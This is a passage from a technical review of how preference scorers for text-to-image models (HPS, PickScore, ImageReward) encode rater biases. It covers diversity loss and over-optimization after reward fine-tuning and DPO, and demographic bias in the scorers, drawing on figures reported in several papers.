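The rating instructions explain much of the table. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 people to build HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2. Of these, 37 were between 25 and 35 years old, and none had special training in art. Under the guidelines, raters were to rank a more attractive and faithful-looking image first even when another image matched the prompt better. In one example, where the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, an image with elf ears instead of horns ranks above a blurry, misshapen one. Raters were to rely on the prompt mainly when two images looked about equally good.

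Wu and colleagues also used ChatGPT to remove words about sharpness, light and image quality, among other things, from the users' prompts. The dataset therefore probably contains few prompts that ask for blur or darkness, so a scorer trained on it has few examples from which to learn that such a request should change the ranking.

The best defense of the scorers is that they do what their makers intended. HPSv2.1 chose the prettier image over the one that followed the prompt more closely in a large share of pairs, and its raters had instructions to do much the same. Guo and colleagues accept this and object to the goal itself. Their test also takes its correct answers from judgments of how well each image matches the prompt, whereas the scorers predict preference, and nobody asked ordinary users which image they preferred. But someone who asks for a dim, grainy picture has stated a preference,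 and a scorer that ignores it in favor of a prettier image is a poor guide to what that person wants.

PickScore was trained on the choices of visitors to a web application. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) logged more than 500,000 of these comparisons for *Pick-a-Pic*. According to *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), the visitors submitted their own prompts and could declare a tie. The instructions were to click the image they personally preferred. Someone who has just written a prompt presumably cares whether the image follows it, which could explain why the two scorers trained on users' choices have the highest accuracy of the six. But six scorers are a small sample, their datasets differ in many other ways, and ImageReward does better than the first HPS by AUROC.

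ImageReward's hired raters judged each image's match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the images. A small experiment suggests that the wording of rating instructions affects rankings. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank images of faces under instructions that mentioned either "aesthetic preference" or "image fidelity/quality". Participants tended to rank the faces they found attractive higher in both cases, but the tendency was stronger with "aesthetic preference". Scorers also differ in how they treat race and gender. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that HPS and ImageReward generally rank images of White people highest.

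### How often raters agree

Any two HPDv2 raters agreed on 78.1% of test pairs on average, but the rate depended heavily on which generators had made the images. It was 93% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, a much weaker generator, and 65% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against its close relative 1.4. In reward fine-tuning, the scorer compares images from a single generator, so 65% is the more relevant figure, and agreement on such images may be even lower. Easy pairs also help explain why HPSv2 reached 83.3% accuracy on this test set, well above the 65–70% that Jena and colleagues gave for preference scorers in general. Pick-a-Pic records only one user's choice for each comparison, so agreement between its users can't be measured directly.

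To get more consistent labels, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, admitted raters to their HPDv3 project only if they gave the expected answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs that professional artists had already judged. About 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40 years old. Raters had instructions to weigh fine detail, artistry and aesthetics, and not to judge only by how well the image matched the text. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5%, against 59.9% for HPDv2. The 59.9% evidently comes from a different measure than the 78.1% above. Some of the improvement may come from the entrance test, because it selects people who share the artists' taste.

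Of the pairs that went through this process, training used only those with a confidence above 95%. Guo and colleagues object that this throws out disagreement, which is where unconventional tastes would appear. The filter is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it can't separate them from answers that reflect a minority taste. It also removes pairs where the choice was close. Scorers turn differences in score into odds, so training only on near-unanimous choices probably also widens the gaps between scores.

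### Whether newer scorers are less biased

HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It is clearly better than HPSv2 at predicting typical choices, with 76.9% accuracy on HPDv3's test set compared with 65.3%. But it did worse than HPSv2.1 on Guo and colleagues' unconventional prompts, and much worse than HPSv2 on negative emotions.

The move to vision-language models probably did not cause HPSv3's low score. When asked which image fitted the prompt, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant GPT-5-Chat picked the same one as Qwen3-VL in 85.3% of pairs, even though the researchers counted its ties as votes for the conventional image. So a model of this kind can recognize a good match to an unusual prompt. HPSv3's training data and instructions seem a likelier explanation.

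HPSv3 is the only purpose-built preference scorer of this newer type in the comparison, so the result may not hold for others of its type. Guo and colleagues also criticize VisionReward, which combines separate ratings of many visual qualities, because its definition of a good image gives too much weight to brightness, positive mood and prominent subjects. They didn't include VisionReward among the scorers in the table.

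### From a scorer's taste to a generator's

Preference scorers differ in whether they reward bright, saturated images. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), which studied models that fill in missing parts of a picture, found that HPSv2 rewarded bright light, vivid color and rich detail, whereas PickScore rewarded dim light, muted color and simple compositions. However, when Ma and colleagues used PickScore to select the best images over several rounds, the results were oversaturated. Both findings are based on looking at sample images, and the qualities PickScore appears to reward may depend on the images it has to choose among. The evidence that scorers reward smoothness and gloss is less direct, because Guo and colleagues' prompts for blur and noise usually asked for other unattractive qualities too.

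Measuring a scorer's preferences isn't enough to predict how strongly a generator tuned with it will adopt them. Methods such as GRPO compare images made for the same prompt, so a bias toward happy faces has no immediate effect if every face in the group is angry. The effect also depends on the generator's original style. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, tuning with HPSv2 made BrushNet's images excessively bright and detailed, but the same scorer suited FLUX.1 Fill, whose images were plain before tuning.

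Guo and colleagues also tested ten generators, and their results show how poorly a test of a scorer can predict the effect of tuning on it. They used HPSv3 to score each generator's ordinary and unconventional images against the plain caption. A large drop in score from the ordinary image to the unconventional one means that the generator roughened the picture when asked. The average drop was 5.2 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but only 2.8 for a copy tuned with Flow-GRPO to raise PickScore. It was 4.9 for another copy tuned with the same method to pass GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear in an image. This comparison suggests that PickScore, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the first copy less responsive to these requests, though the two training runs may have differed in other ways.

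Yet PickScore had the highest accuracy of the six preference scorers in the table. It usually scored an image that followed the unusual prompt higher than one that ignored it. During tuning, though, most images in a group may follow the prompt to some degree, and a small, consistent scoring advantage for the cleaner ones would be enough to push the generator toward polished images.

DanceFlux, a version of the open generator FLUX.1-dev tuned with DanceGRPO, had a drop of only 1.1 points, compared with 3.2 for FLUX.1-dev itself. On about 64% of prompts, its unconventional image matched the request no better than its ordinary one. But preference tuning doesn't always have this effect. FLUX.1 Krea, a related model that was also preference-tuned, had a drop of 4.4 points. Guo and colleagues suggest that Krea did better because its developers started from a less processed version of FLUX and tuned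 it only lightly, or because they didn't aim for an average taste.

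## Measured losses of variety after reward fine-tuning

In several before-and-after experiments, plain reinforcement learning on a preference score cut the diversity of outputs for the same prompt by 40–50%. In one experiment with much lighter tuning, some methods lost almost no diversity by one measure. Most of the figures come from papers that propose a way to prevent the loss, so the researchers who measured the loss also chose how to run the methods that showed it.

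### Early reports

The first reports of collapse, including the one by Clark and colleagues in 2023, relied on looking at the pictures.

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION predictor, using the same 45 animal names. They compared methods at the same score, about 7 on the LAION scale, so that no method looked worse just because it had trained longer. At that score, the images from DDPO and from AlignProp (which uses the scorer's gradient, like DRaFT) had much the same style, background and sunlight. Zhang and colleagues considered the images from their own method, TDPO, more varied.

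They too judged this by eye. They also gave every animal the same initial noise, which can make backgrounds similar even without tuning.

### Fewer different images for the same prompt

Liu, Li and colleagues measured the loss of variety in 2026 while testing DRIFT, their remedy for it. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the 45 animal names and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on more complex prompts with several objects and scenes. They used either PickScore or HPSv2 as the scorer. For each of 40 prompts, they generated 40 images, using the same seeds for every model.

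The table shows the results for DDPO and GRPO without a KL penalty. DreamSim diversity is the average squared distance between the DreamSim representations of images made for the same prompt. CLIP diversity is calculated the same way, using CLIP representations.

| Generator and tuning | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Vendi score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, base | 0.748 | 0.268 | 79.0 | 1 |
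| DDPO, PickScore | 0.397 | 0.106 | 39.2 | 0.22 |
| GRPO, PickScore | 0.380 | 0.111 | 36.9 | 0.20 |
| DDPO, HPSv2 | 0.427 | 0.108 | 41.5 | 0.33 |
| GRPO, HPSv2 | 0.425 | 0.110 | 40.8 | 0.29 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, base | 0.647 | 0.213 | 72.7 | 1 |
| GRPO, PickScore | 0.376 | 0.097 | 36.2 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, HPSv2 | 0.387 | 0.142 | 33.8 | 0.07 |

GRPO with PickScore removed 49% of the older generator's within-prompt diversity and 42% of the newer one's, as measured by DreamSim. The sample images repeat the same breeds, poses and backgrounds. In larger tests, with 100 prompts for the older generator and 200 for the newer one, the losses were 45% and 44%, so the choice of 40 prompts doesn't explain the result. The narrow set of animal names doesn't explain it either, since the newer generator trained on more complex prompts and lost nearly as much.

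The recall column exaggerates the loss of variety. Liu, Li and colleagues measured recall against the base model's own images, so the base model scores 1 by construction, and even a fresh set of images from it would probably score lower. CADS, a sampling method that raised all three other measures on Stable Diffusion 1.5, had a recall of only 0.66. The newer generator's drop to 0.07 probably reflects both a loss of variety and a change of style.

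The 40 images of a single prompt cannot have a Vendi score of 79, so the calculation must have pooled images from different prompts. The fall from 79.0 to 36.9 could therefore mean that images of the same animal became more alike, that images of different animals did, or both. DreamSim diversity, which compares images only within a prompt, shows at least that images of the same animal became more alike.

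Shared features between the scorers and the measures may also bias the results, since PickScore, HPSv2 and DreamSim are all built at least partly from CLIP. Tuning gives every image the features that the scorer rewards, so a measure using similar features might rate the images as more alike than a viewer would. The results for GRPO with PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are consistent with this, as CLIP diversity fell by 59%, more than DreamSim diversity did. But with HPSv2 on the newer generator, CLIP diversity fell by 33%, against 40% for DreamSim, so the overlap may distort individual figures but doesn't consistently inflate the loss.

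Liu, Li and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.01 or less for DreamSim diversity, far smaller than the drops. However, they list a single random seed in their settings, so these figures may not include variation between training runs.

### Less range when prompts ask for it

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivGenBench, a benchmark for measuring the breadth of a generator's output. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 each for faces, styles, layouts and tones.

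The prompts for face portraits combine an age, an ethnicity, a gender and a feature such as arched eyebrows. A face-recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers. The score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs, so a lower score means more varied faces.

The style prompts name 27 kinds of painting, such as Rococo or Fauvism. For each generated image, the benchmark finds the closest match in style among a set of real paintings from WikiArt. A generator that paints everything the same way will keep matching the same few paintings. Style coverage is the estimated number of different paintings the generator would match if it made unlimited images, divided by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings.

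The layout prompts ask for two to five copies of an everyday object. An object detector draws a box around each copy, and the score is one minus the average overlap between the boxes in different images. This part of the benchmark compares images made for the same prompt, so it measures within-prompt diversity.

The tone prompts specify things like dim light or neon colors. The score is the sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across images.

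Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with three methods, using either HPSv2.1 alone or HPSv2.1 plus a CLIP score for how well the image matches its prompt. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO ran for 300 steps. SRPO, another reward fine-tuning method, ran for 20 steps, as its developers recommend. The last three columns of the table measure quality and prompt-following.

| Tuning | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variance | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
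|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 | 0.315 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 | 0.293 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 | 0.283 | 0.517 |
| SRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 | 0.302 | 0.623 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.581 |
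| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 | 0.343 | 0.317 | 0.636 |
| SRPO, HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 | 0.310 | 0.309 | 0.659 |

Flow-GRPO with HPSv2.1 reduced variety the most. It cut style coverage by 75%, tonal variance by 59% and layout variety by 31%, and it made faces more alike. In the sample images, prompts for different people produced nearly the same face, and prompts for dark or black-and-white pictures produced the usual bright look. DanceGRPO lost less variety with the same scorer, although it raised the HPSv2.1 score almost as much.

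The fall in tonal variance is especially convincing because the measure uses only pixel values and shares no features with the scorer. However, it doesn't check whether an image has the tone the prompt asked for, so a generator that picked tones at random could score well. The layout measure can also reward errors. If one image shows three boats and another shows five, two of the boxes have no match, which counts as a difference in layout. A generator that miscounts therefore appears more varied, and Chen and colleagues show DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO both drawing the wrong number of objects. These flaws could hide a loss of variety, but they can't explain the losses in the table.

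Before fine-tuning, FLUX.1-dev had a style coverage of only 0.179, so its range was much narrower than that of real paintings. Generators that start with more range might lose more or less than FLUX.1-dev did.

Chen and colleagues also ran one of the few studies in which people judged variety. Twenty people looked at 80 sets of images from FLUX.1-dev, the three tuned versions and a version tuned with Chen and colleagues' own method. They chose the model whose images best showed the variety the prompts asked for without repetition. If the models had been equally varied, each would have won about 20% of the votes. On tone, FLUX.1-dev got 26.7%, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. On style, FLUX.1-dev got 18.2% and Flow-GRPO 8.6%.

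So people noticed the losses that the automatic measures found in tone and style. But the question covered both following the prompt and avoiding repetition, so a low vote could reflect a failure at either. The study also can't show how large a loss has to be before people notice it.

### Rising scores and worse images

The same tuning run shows over-optimization, in which the training score keeps rising while independent measures of quality or prompt-following fall. With Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 rose from 0.310 to 0.367, while the CLIP score fell from 0.315 to 0.283 and GenEval from 0.663 to 0.517.

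Other preference scorers did not reveal the problem. After the same run, PickScore barely changed, from 0.240 to 0.239, and ImageReward rose from 1.670 to 1.703, so a developer who checked the tuned model with either one would have had little reason to stop training. Of the other scorers that Chen and colleagues used to rate general appeal, only the score from an aesthetic predictor fell clearly, from 6.42 to 5.89.

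Chen and colleagues' result points to a weakness in how Zhang and colleagues measured over-optimization in 2024. Zhang and colleagues tuned a generator on one scorer and tracked its images with another, treating a fall or a slow rise in the second score as a warning sign. For generators tuned on HPSv2, the second scorer was PickScore, which hardly moved in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A fall in the second score is still good evidence of over-optimization, but a level score proves little.

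Zhang and colleagues found that when DDPO updated the generator 100 times per round of sampled images, instead of twice, the training score rose faster but over-optimization got worse.

Over-optimization and lost variety often occur together, but either can occur without much of the other. When Chen and colleagues added CLIP to the training score, Flow-GRPO regained most of its prompt-following but not all of its variety. Its CLIP score ended slightly above that of FLUX.1-dev, and GenEval fell only to 0.636, but style coverage still dropped by 26% and tonal variance by 23%.

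Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) give an example of the reverse in *Explore or Converge?* They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION predictor with DPOK, a reinforcement learning method that uses a KL penalty. The model's ImageReward score fell from 0.916 to 0.793, while variety measured by LPIPS barely changed, from 0.646 to 0.643.

### Cases with little loss

Yan and colleagues stopped each method when its LAION score was close to 6.0, about half a point above the base model's 5.5. At that point, DDPO had lost only 7% of its diversity as measured by LPIPS, which fell from 0.646 to 0.601. In Liu, Li and colleagues' test with PickScore, DDPO lost 47% of its diversity as measured by DreamSim.

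The small gain in score probably explains much of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues saw DDPO's images become uniform at a score of about 7. But LPIPS may not have captured repeated poses and compositions, because it focuses on low-level features. The Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognizes objects confidently and finds many different kinds, fell from 30.3 to 26.2 for DDPO and to 28.2 for DPOK, even though DPOK's LPIPS barely changed. Those falls could come from fewer kinds of objects or from objects that are harder to recognize.

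After SRPO training on HPSv2.1 alone, FLUX.1-dev produced more varied faces, more styles and slightly more varied layouts, and only tonal variance fell. However, its HPSv2.1 score also fell, from 0.310 to 0.296, and was unchanged when the training reward included CLIP. SRPO did change the generator, since training on HPSv2.1 alone raised its aesthetic predictor rating from 6.42 to 6.61. But these results don't show that a generator can raise its HPSv2.1 score substantially without losing variety.

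Adding CLIP to the training score reduced most of the losses of variety for Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, but it also lowered their HPSv2.1 scores somewhat. Flow-GRPO kept a little over half of its HPSv2.1 gain, and its face similarity returned to about the level of FLUX.1-dev. DanceGRPO's faces became more varied than those of FLUX.1-dev, but its style coverage fell further than with HPSv2.1 alone, from 0.130 to 0.108. Unexpectedly, its CLIP score was also lower than when it was trained without CLIP. Chen and colleagues give no error bars for these results, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

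### Scorers, generators and training length

Replacing PickScore with HPSv2 made little difference to the loss of diversity in Liu, Li and colleagues' experiments. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GRPO reduced DreamSim diversity by 43% with HPSv2 and 49% with PickScore. On the newer generator, HPSv2 seems to preserve slightly more diversity than PickScore as measured by DreamSim and clearly more as measured by CLIP, but less as measured by the Vendi score.

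HPSv3 may preserve more variety than PickScore, even though it did worst of the scorers Guo and colleagues tested on unconventional prompts. *DiverseGRPO* tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty. The images had a DreamSim diversity of 0.163 after tuning with HPSv3 and 0.128 with PickScore. The paper doesn't show that the two runs changed the generator by a similar amount, so HPSv3's advantage could come from milder tuning. It also gives no DreamSim score for the untuned generator, so the size of either loss is unknown.

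The two generators in Liu, Li and colleagues' study started with different amounts of variety but ended with almost the same DreamSim diversity (0.380 and 0.376) after GRPO with PickScore. This is weak evidence that tuning pushes different generators toward a common level, because their training prompts, group sizes and samplers also differed.

The evidence on training length is more consistent. *DiverseGRPO* found that variety kept declining during training with plain Flow-GRPO. Liu, Li and colleagues plotted the DreamSim representations of GRPO's images and found that the area they covered shrank steadily. But the loss at a given number of steps also depends on the method. After 300 steps with the same scorer, Flow-GRPO had lost far more style coverage than DanceGRPO.

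### How the choice of baseline affects the results

Nearly all of these papers compare a new remedy with existing methods, and a remedy looks better when those methods do badly. The impression a method gives can therefore depend on who runs the comparison, as two papers on TDPO show. Zhang and colleagues proposed TDPO as a remedy, and its images seemed more varied than DDPO's. Yan and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own remedy. At a similar aesthetic score, TDPO's LPIPS was 0.517, the lowest of all the methods they tested and well below DDPO's 0.601. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues judged variety by eye and at a higher aesthetic score.

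The settings for the older methods also matter. *DiverseGRPO* removed the KL penalty from Flow-GRPO because it slowed improvement in quality too much for a direct comparison. This is reasonable for studying unrestrained tuning, but it removes the standard protection against lost variety. Chen and colleagues took their Flow-GRPO settings from a stable run with PickScore and used them with HPSv2.1. Those settings may not suit HPSv2.1, which could explain some of Flow-GRPO's very large losses of variety.

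In Liu, Li and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, plain GRPO, trained only to raise PickScore, reached a normalized PickScore of 0.59, while DRIFT, which also rewards variety, reached 0.92. This gap suggests a problem, because a method with a single goal would normally do at least as well on that goal as a method with two. The plain run may have stopped early, in which case longer training could have removed even more variety. Or it may have collapsed onto mediocre images before finding better ones, in which case a better-run GRPO might have reached the same score with a smaller loss of variety.

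## Measured effects of direct preference optimization

In the most direct test, DPO on stored pairs of images left the variety of Stable Diffusion 1.5's output almost unchanged by one measure and slightly lower by another. But few studies measure variety after DPO, and their results conflict. Too much training can also damage the images, and some measures of variety don't distinguish this damage from diversity.

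### The Diffusion-DPO loss

Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred image and a rejected one. Training adds noise to both images at a randomly chosen level. The tuned model and a frozen copy of the base model then predict the noise. For the preferred image, let

d_w = ‖ε_w − ε_tuned(x_w)‖² − ‖ε_w − ε_base(x_w)‖²

where x_w is the noisy image and ε_w is the noise in it. This is the tuned model's error minus the base model's error, so a negative value means that tuning has improved the prediction. A lower error roughly means that the model is more likely to produce such an image. With d_l defined the same way for the rejected image, the loss is

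L = −log σ(−B(d_w − d_l))

averaged over pairs and noise levels, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The factor B is the strength parameter β times the number of denoising steps, and times a weight that is constant in practice.

The two models are identical at the start, so both differences are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If B is 2,500, and the error falls by 0.0002 on the preferred image and rises by 0.0002 on the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.31. With a larger β, a smaller gap gives the same loss, so the tuned model can fit the pairs while staying closer to the base model.

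*Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that each DPO update amounts to supervised training toward the preferred image and away from the rejected one, multiplied by Bσ(B(d_w − d_l)). In the example, this multiplier starts at 1,250 and falls to 672 when d_w − d_l is −0.0004 and to 17 when it is −0.002. Pairs that the model has already separated therefore have little further effect on training.

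### The same optimum, reached from stored pairs

In theory, DPO has the same optimal solution as reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty. In that solution, an image's score equals β log(p*/p₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the usual rule for converting score differences into preference odds. The constant cancels because both images have the same prompt, which leaves a loss with no scorer. With unlimited pairs covering every kind of image, DPO would therefore lose as much variety as reward fine-tuning at the same β.

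Diffusion-DPO only approximates the exact DPO loss, because the probability that a diffusion model produces a given image is too hard to compute. The method instead minimizes an upper bound on that loss and uses noisy versions of the stored images in place of the model's own denoising paths.

*A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) points out that the coverage of DPO's preference pairs also limits what it can learn, because DPO never samples from the model being tuned. This may protect variety, but it also means that the loss doesn't penalize kinds of bad images that are missing from the pairs. Because Pick-a-Pic records one person's choice per comparison, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the model favors the chosen image more strongly, even if half of all people would have chosen the other one.

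### A wider gap with worse predictions

The loss depends only on the gap between the two differences. In the example, the errors could instead rise by 0.0004 on the preferred image and 0.0008 on the rejected one. The loss would still be 0.31, but the model would be worse on both images.

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that when they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, both errors tended to rise during training while the gap between them widened, and image quality could deteriorate.

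Two images for the same prompt have a lot in common, so an update that raises the error on the rejected image can also raise it on the preferred one. For a small step, the change in the preferred image's error is proportional to −(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l), where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the preferred and rejected images' errors. If g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the expression in parentheses is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the preferred image's error rises. *Diffusion-SDPO* shrinks the rejected image's gradient to prevent this. Multiplying that gradient by 0.625 would hold the preferred image's error steady in this example. The method estimates the factor from the model's outputs and adds a safety margin.

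A higher denoising error could show up as oversaturated color, distorted shapes or some other damage, and it doesn't measure variety.

A toy experiment by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, helps to distinguish damaged outputs from lost variety. They trained a small diffusion model to produce points on a circle in a 32-dimensional space, then used DPO to favor the right half. The points moved to the right, as intended, but many also left the circle. Points off the circle correspond to images that no longer look real. If these points scatter widely enough, the average distance between points can rise even as the model stops covering the left half of the circle.

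Wang and colleagues found that FID against COCO photographs generally rose during DPO training of both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The increase could reflect degraded image quality, a change of style, lost variety or a mixture of these.

### How far DPO moves the generator

DPO may preserve variety because it changes the generator so little. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, describe DPO's changes to Stable Diffusion 1.5 as subtle. They tested the publicly released Diffusion-DPO model on 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic's validation set and found that d_w was lower than d_l in 48% of them, about what guessing would give. Yet the model's images scored higher on PickScore than the base model's in 78% of comparisons, so DPO had improved the score without learning to rank unseen pairs.

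When Kang and colleagues raised the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁸, the quality of the model's output collapsed. The model's average win rate against the base model, over five scorers, fell from 69% to 24%. Its output may not have lost variety, however.

Several variants try to move the generator further from the base model without degrading its images. Li and colleagues argue that the shrinking multiplier makes training appear to converge too early. Their method replaces it with one that decreases linearly but stays above zero, and slowly updates the comparison model toward the tuned model. Kang and colleagues also update the comparison model, but freeze it once it has moved a set distance from the base model, because unrestricted updates ruined the images.

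Both variants raised preference scores. They also let the tuned model differ more from the base model, which in theory allows a greater loss of diversity, but the higher scores aren't evidence that this happened.

The claim that DPO stops too early is compatible with the finding in *Diffusion-SDPO* that DPO degrades the model. The multiplier depends on the gap, and the gap can widen while the model gets worse at both preferred and rejected images, if it gets worse at the rejected ones faster.

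### Variety compared with the base model

The most direct figures come from *SEE-DPO* (Shekhar, Singh and Zhang, 2024), which used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generated one reference image and ten others for each of 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts. RMSE measures the typical difference between two images' pixels, and SSIM measures how similar the images are in local brightness, contrast and structure. D3PO and SPO apply a DPO loss to images that the generator makes during training, and use PickScore or a version of it to select the preferred one.

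| Model | Source of the training pairs | RMSE (higher is more varied) | SSIM (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, base | None | 0.3745 | 0.2100 |
| Diffusion-DPO | Stored human choices | 0.3736 | 0.2406 |
| D3PO | New images, PickScore | 0.2455 | 0.4190 |
| SPO | New images, a version of PickScore | 0.4446 | 0.1666 |

Diffusion-DPO's RMSE was practically the same as the base model's, while its SSIM rose modestly, which suggests a small loss of variety. But pixel measures capture differences in pose and composition poorly, and they also respond to changes unrelated to variety. Stronger contrast, for example, raises RMSE and could hide a loss. SPO's apparent gain may not reflect greater variety either, because blurred or distorted images also differ in their pixels. Shekhar and colleagues call for a measure that better matches human judgment, after their participants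 saw an improvement in variety that did not show up in RMSE.

D3PO's RMSE was 34% below the base model's. The drop may be due more to that particular run than to DPO, since D3PO ended with a lower PickScore than Diffusion-DPO even though it had trained on PickScore. In Yan and colleagues' comparison of lightly tuned models, D3PO lost almost no variety, with an LPIPS of 0.640 compared with 0.646 for the base model. The two studies used different scorers, amounts of training and measures, so we can't tell from them how much variety models usually lose with D3PO.

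Wang and colleagues report less favorable results for standard DPO. They tracked LPIPS between images for the same prompt and the variance of DINO features. By both measures, DPO's images were less varied than those from their own variant, APO, and the difference grew during training. They conclude that DPO gradually concentrates on a few kinds of images. However, comparing two tuned models doesn't show how much diversity either has lost relative to the base model. Their standard DPO run also needed about 2,000 steps, twice as many as Kang and colleagues used on the same generator, which may have given diversity more time to decline.

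Two studies of other kinds of generators add little evidence about how DPO affects variety. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, Rao and Rachuri (2026) applied DPO to Janus-Pro, which builds an image from a sequence of discrete tokens. They had at most 288 pairs of images, and the loss for image generation stayed near log 2, which means the model learned almost nothing. The experiment therefore can't show how successful DPO affects variety. *FlowCPO* (2026) introduces a related method for flow models and measures the Vendi score over eight images per prompt. The paper doesn't claim that its method generally produces more varied images than the flow version of DPO, but it does confirm that stronger guidance lowers variety.

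One variant seems to increase variety. Shekhar and colleagues changed the loss to compare the tuned model with a flattened version of the base model, in which rare images are less rare. They raised the base model's probabilities to the power 1/(1 + γ), with γ = 3 for Diffusion-DPO. If the base model produced one look ten times as often as another, the flattened ratio would be about 1.8 to 1. RMSE rose to 0.4299, above the base model's, and SSIM fell to 0.2056. PickScore also improved slightly over ordinary Diffusion-DPO, from 20.79 to 21.01, so the extra differences between images probably aren't all defects.

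### Variety compared with other training methods

The simplest alternative to DPO is supervised training on the preferred images alone, but the studies that compare the two methods mainly report scores. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, Kang and colleagues found that the supervised model had a higher LAION score than the base model 82% of the time, compared with 64% for their own Diffusion-DPO run. Wang and colleagues also found a larger gain in LAION score from supervised training. Supervised training therefore seems to move Stable Diffusion 1.5 further toward a conventionally attractive look. This shift could come with a greater loss of variety, or it could change the style while leaving images just as different from one another.

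Online reinforcement learning, which trains on newly generated images, has produced much larger measured losses of diversity than Diffusion-DPO. In Liu, Li and colleagues' experiments, GRPO cut DreamSim diversity by 40–50%. But the Diffusion-DPO losses were measured differently, and GRPO may also have changed the generator more. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports that its method outperformed the flow version of DPO by a large margin. A fair comparison would measure the diversity of both methods' images at the same score.

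Yan and colleagues compared methods at similar LAION scores. D3PO lost about 1% of its LPIPS diversity, DDPO lost 7%, and DPOK lost less than D3PO. DPOK has a KL penalty, and D3PO's loss function includes a comparison with the base model, whereas DDPO has no such restraint. Staying close to the base model may therefore matter more for diversity than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning. All the methods trained on newly generated images, so the comparison doesn't test whether stored pairs protect variety.

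### The range of images in Pick-a-Pic

If DPO reduces variety, the cause could be the training images rather than people's preferences. With ties removed, the second version of Pick-a-Pic has 851,293 pairs but only 58,960 distinct prompts, or about 14 pairs per prompt. Diffusion models made the images, and Yan and colleagues describe the 500 prompts they selected from the dataset as abstract and surreal. A generator trained on these images could pick up their typical look even if the preference labels were random.

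This explanation fits supervised training better than DPO, because supervised training copies whatever the preferred images have in common. DPO pushes the model toward one image and away from another made for the same prompt, so features that both share should largely cancel out, at least early in training. The explanation also can't directly account for D3PO's large loss of diversity in Shekhar and colleagues' test, because D3PO trained on its own images. The dataset could still have influenced that run through PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic, and through the 4,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts used for training.

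To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one copy of the generator on both the preferred and the rejected images, without preference labels, and compare its variety with that of a DPO model. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier studies trained supervised models on both kinds of images as baselines for preference scores. Measuring the variety of those models would show how much of any loss of variety comes from the dataset alone.

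## Faces, bodies and demographic variety in tuned image generators

Several widely used scorers give higher scores to images of people who look White, young or conventionally attractive, even when the prompt doesn't specify their appearance. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that don't change the generator's weights. The few experiments on tuned generators mostly have similar results, but generated faces can already look very similar before preference tuning.

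### Changing the noise to raise the score

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO, a method that changes the initial noise without changing the generator. ReNO makes an image, scores it, calculates how a small change in each noise value would affect that score, and adjusts the noise to raise the score. After 100 rounds, the same prompt gives a higher-scoring image.

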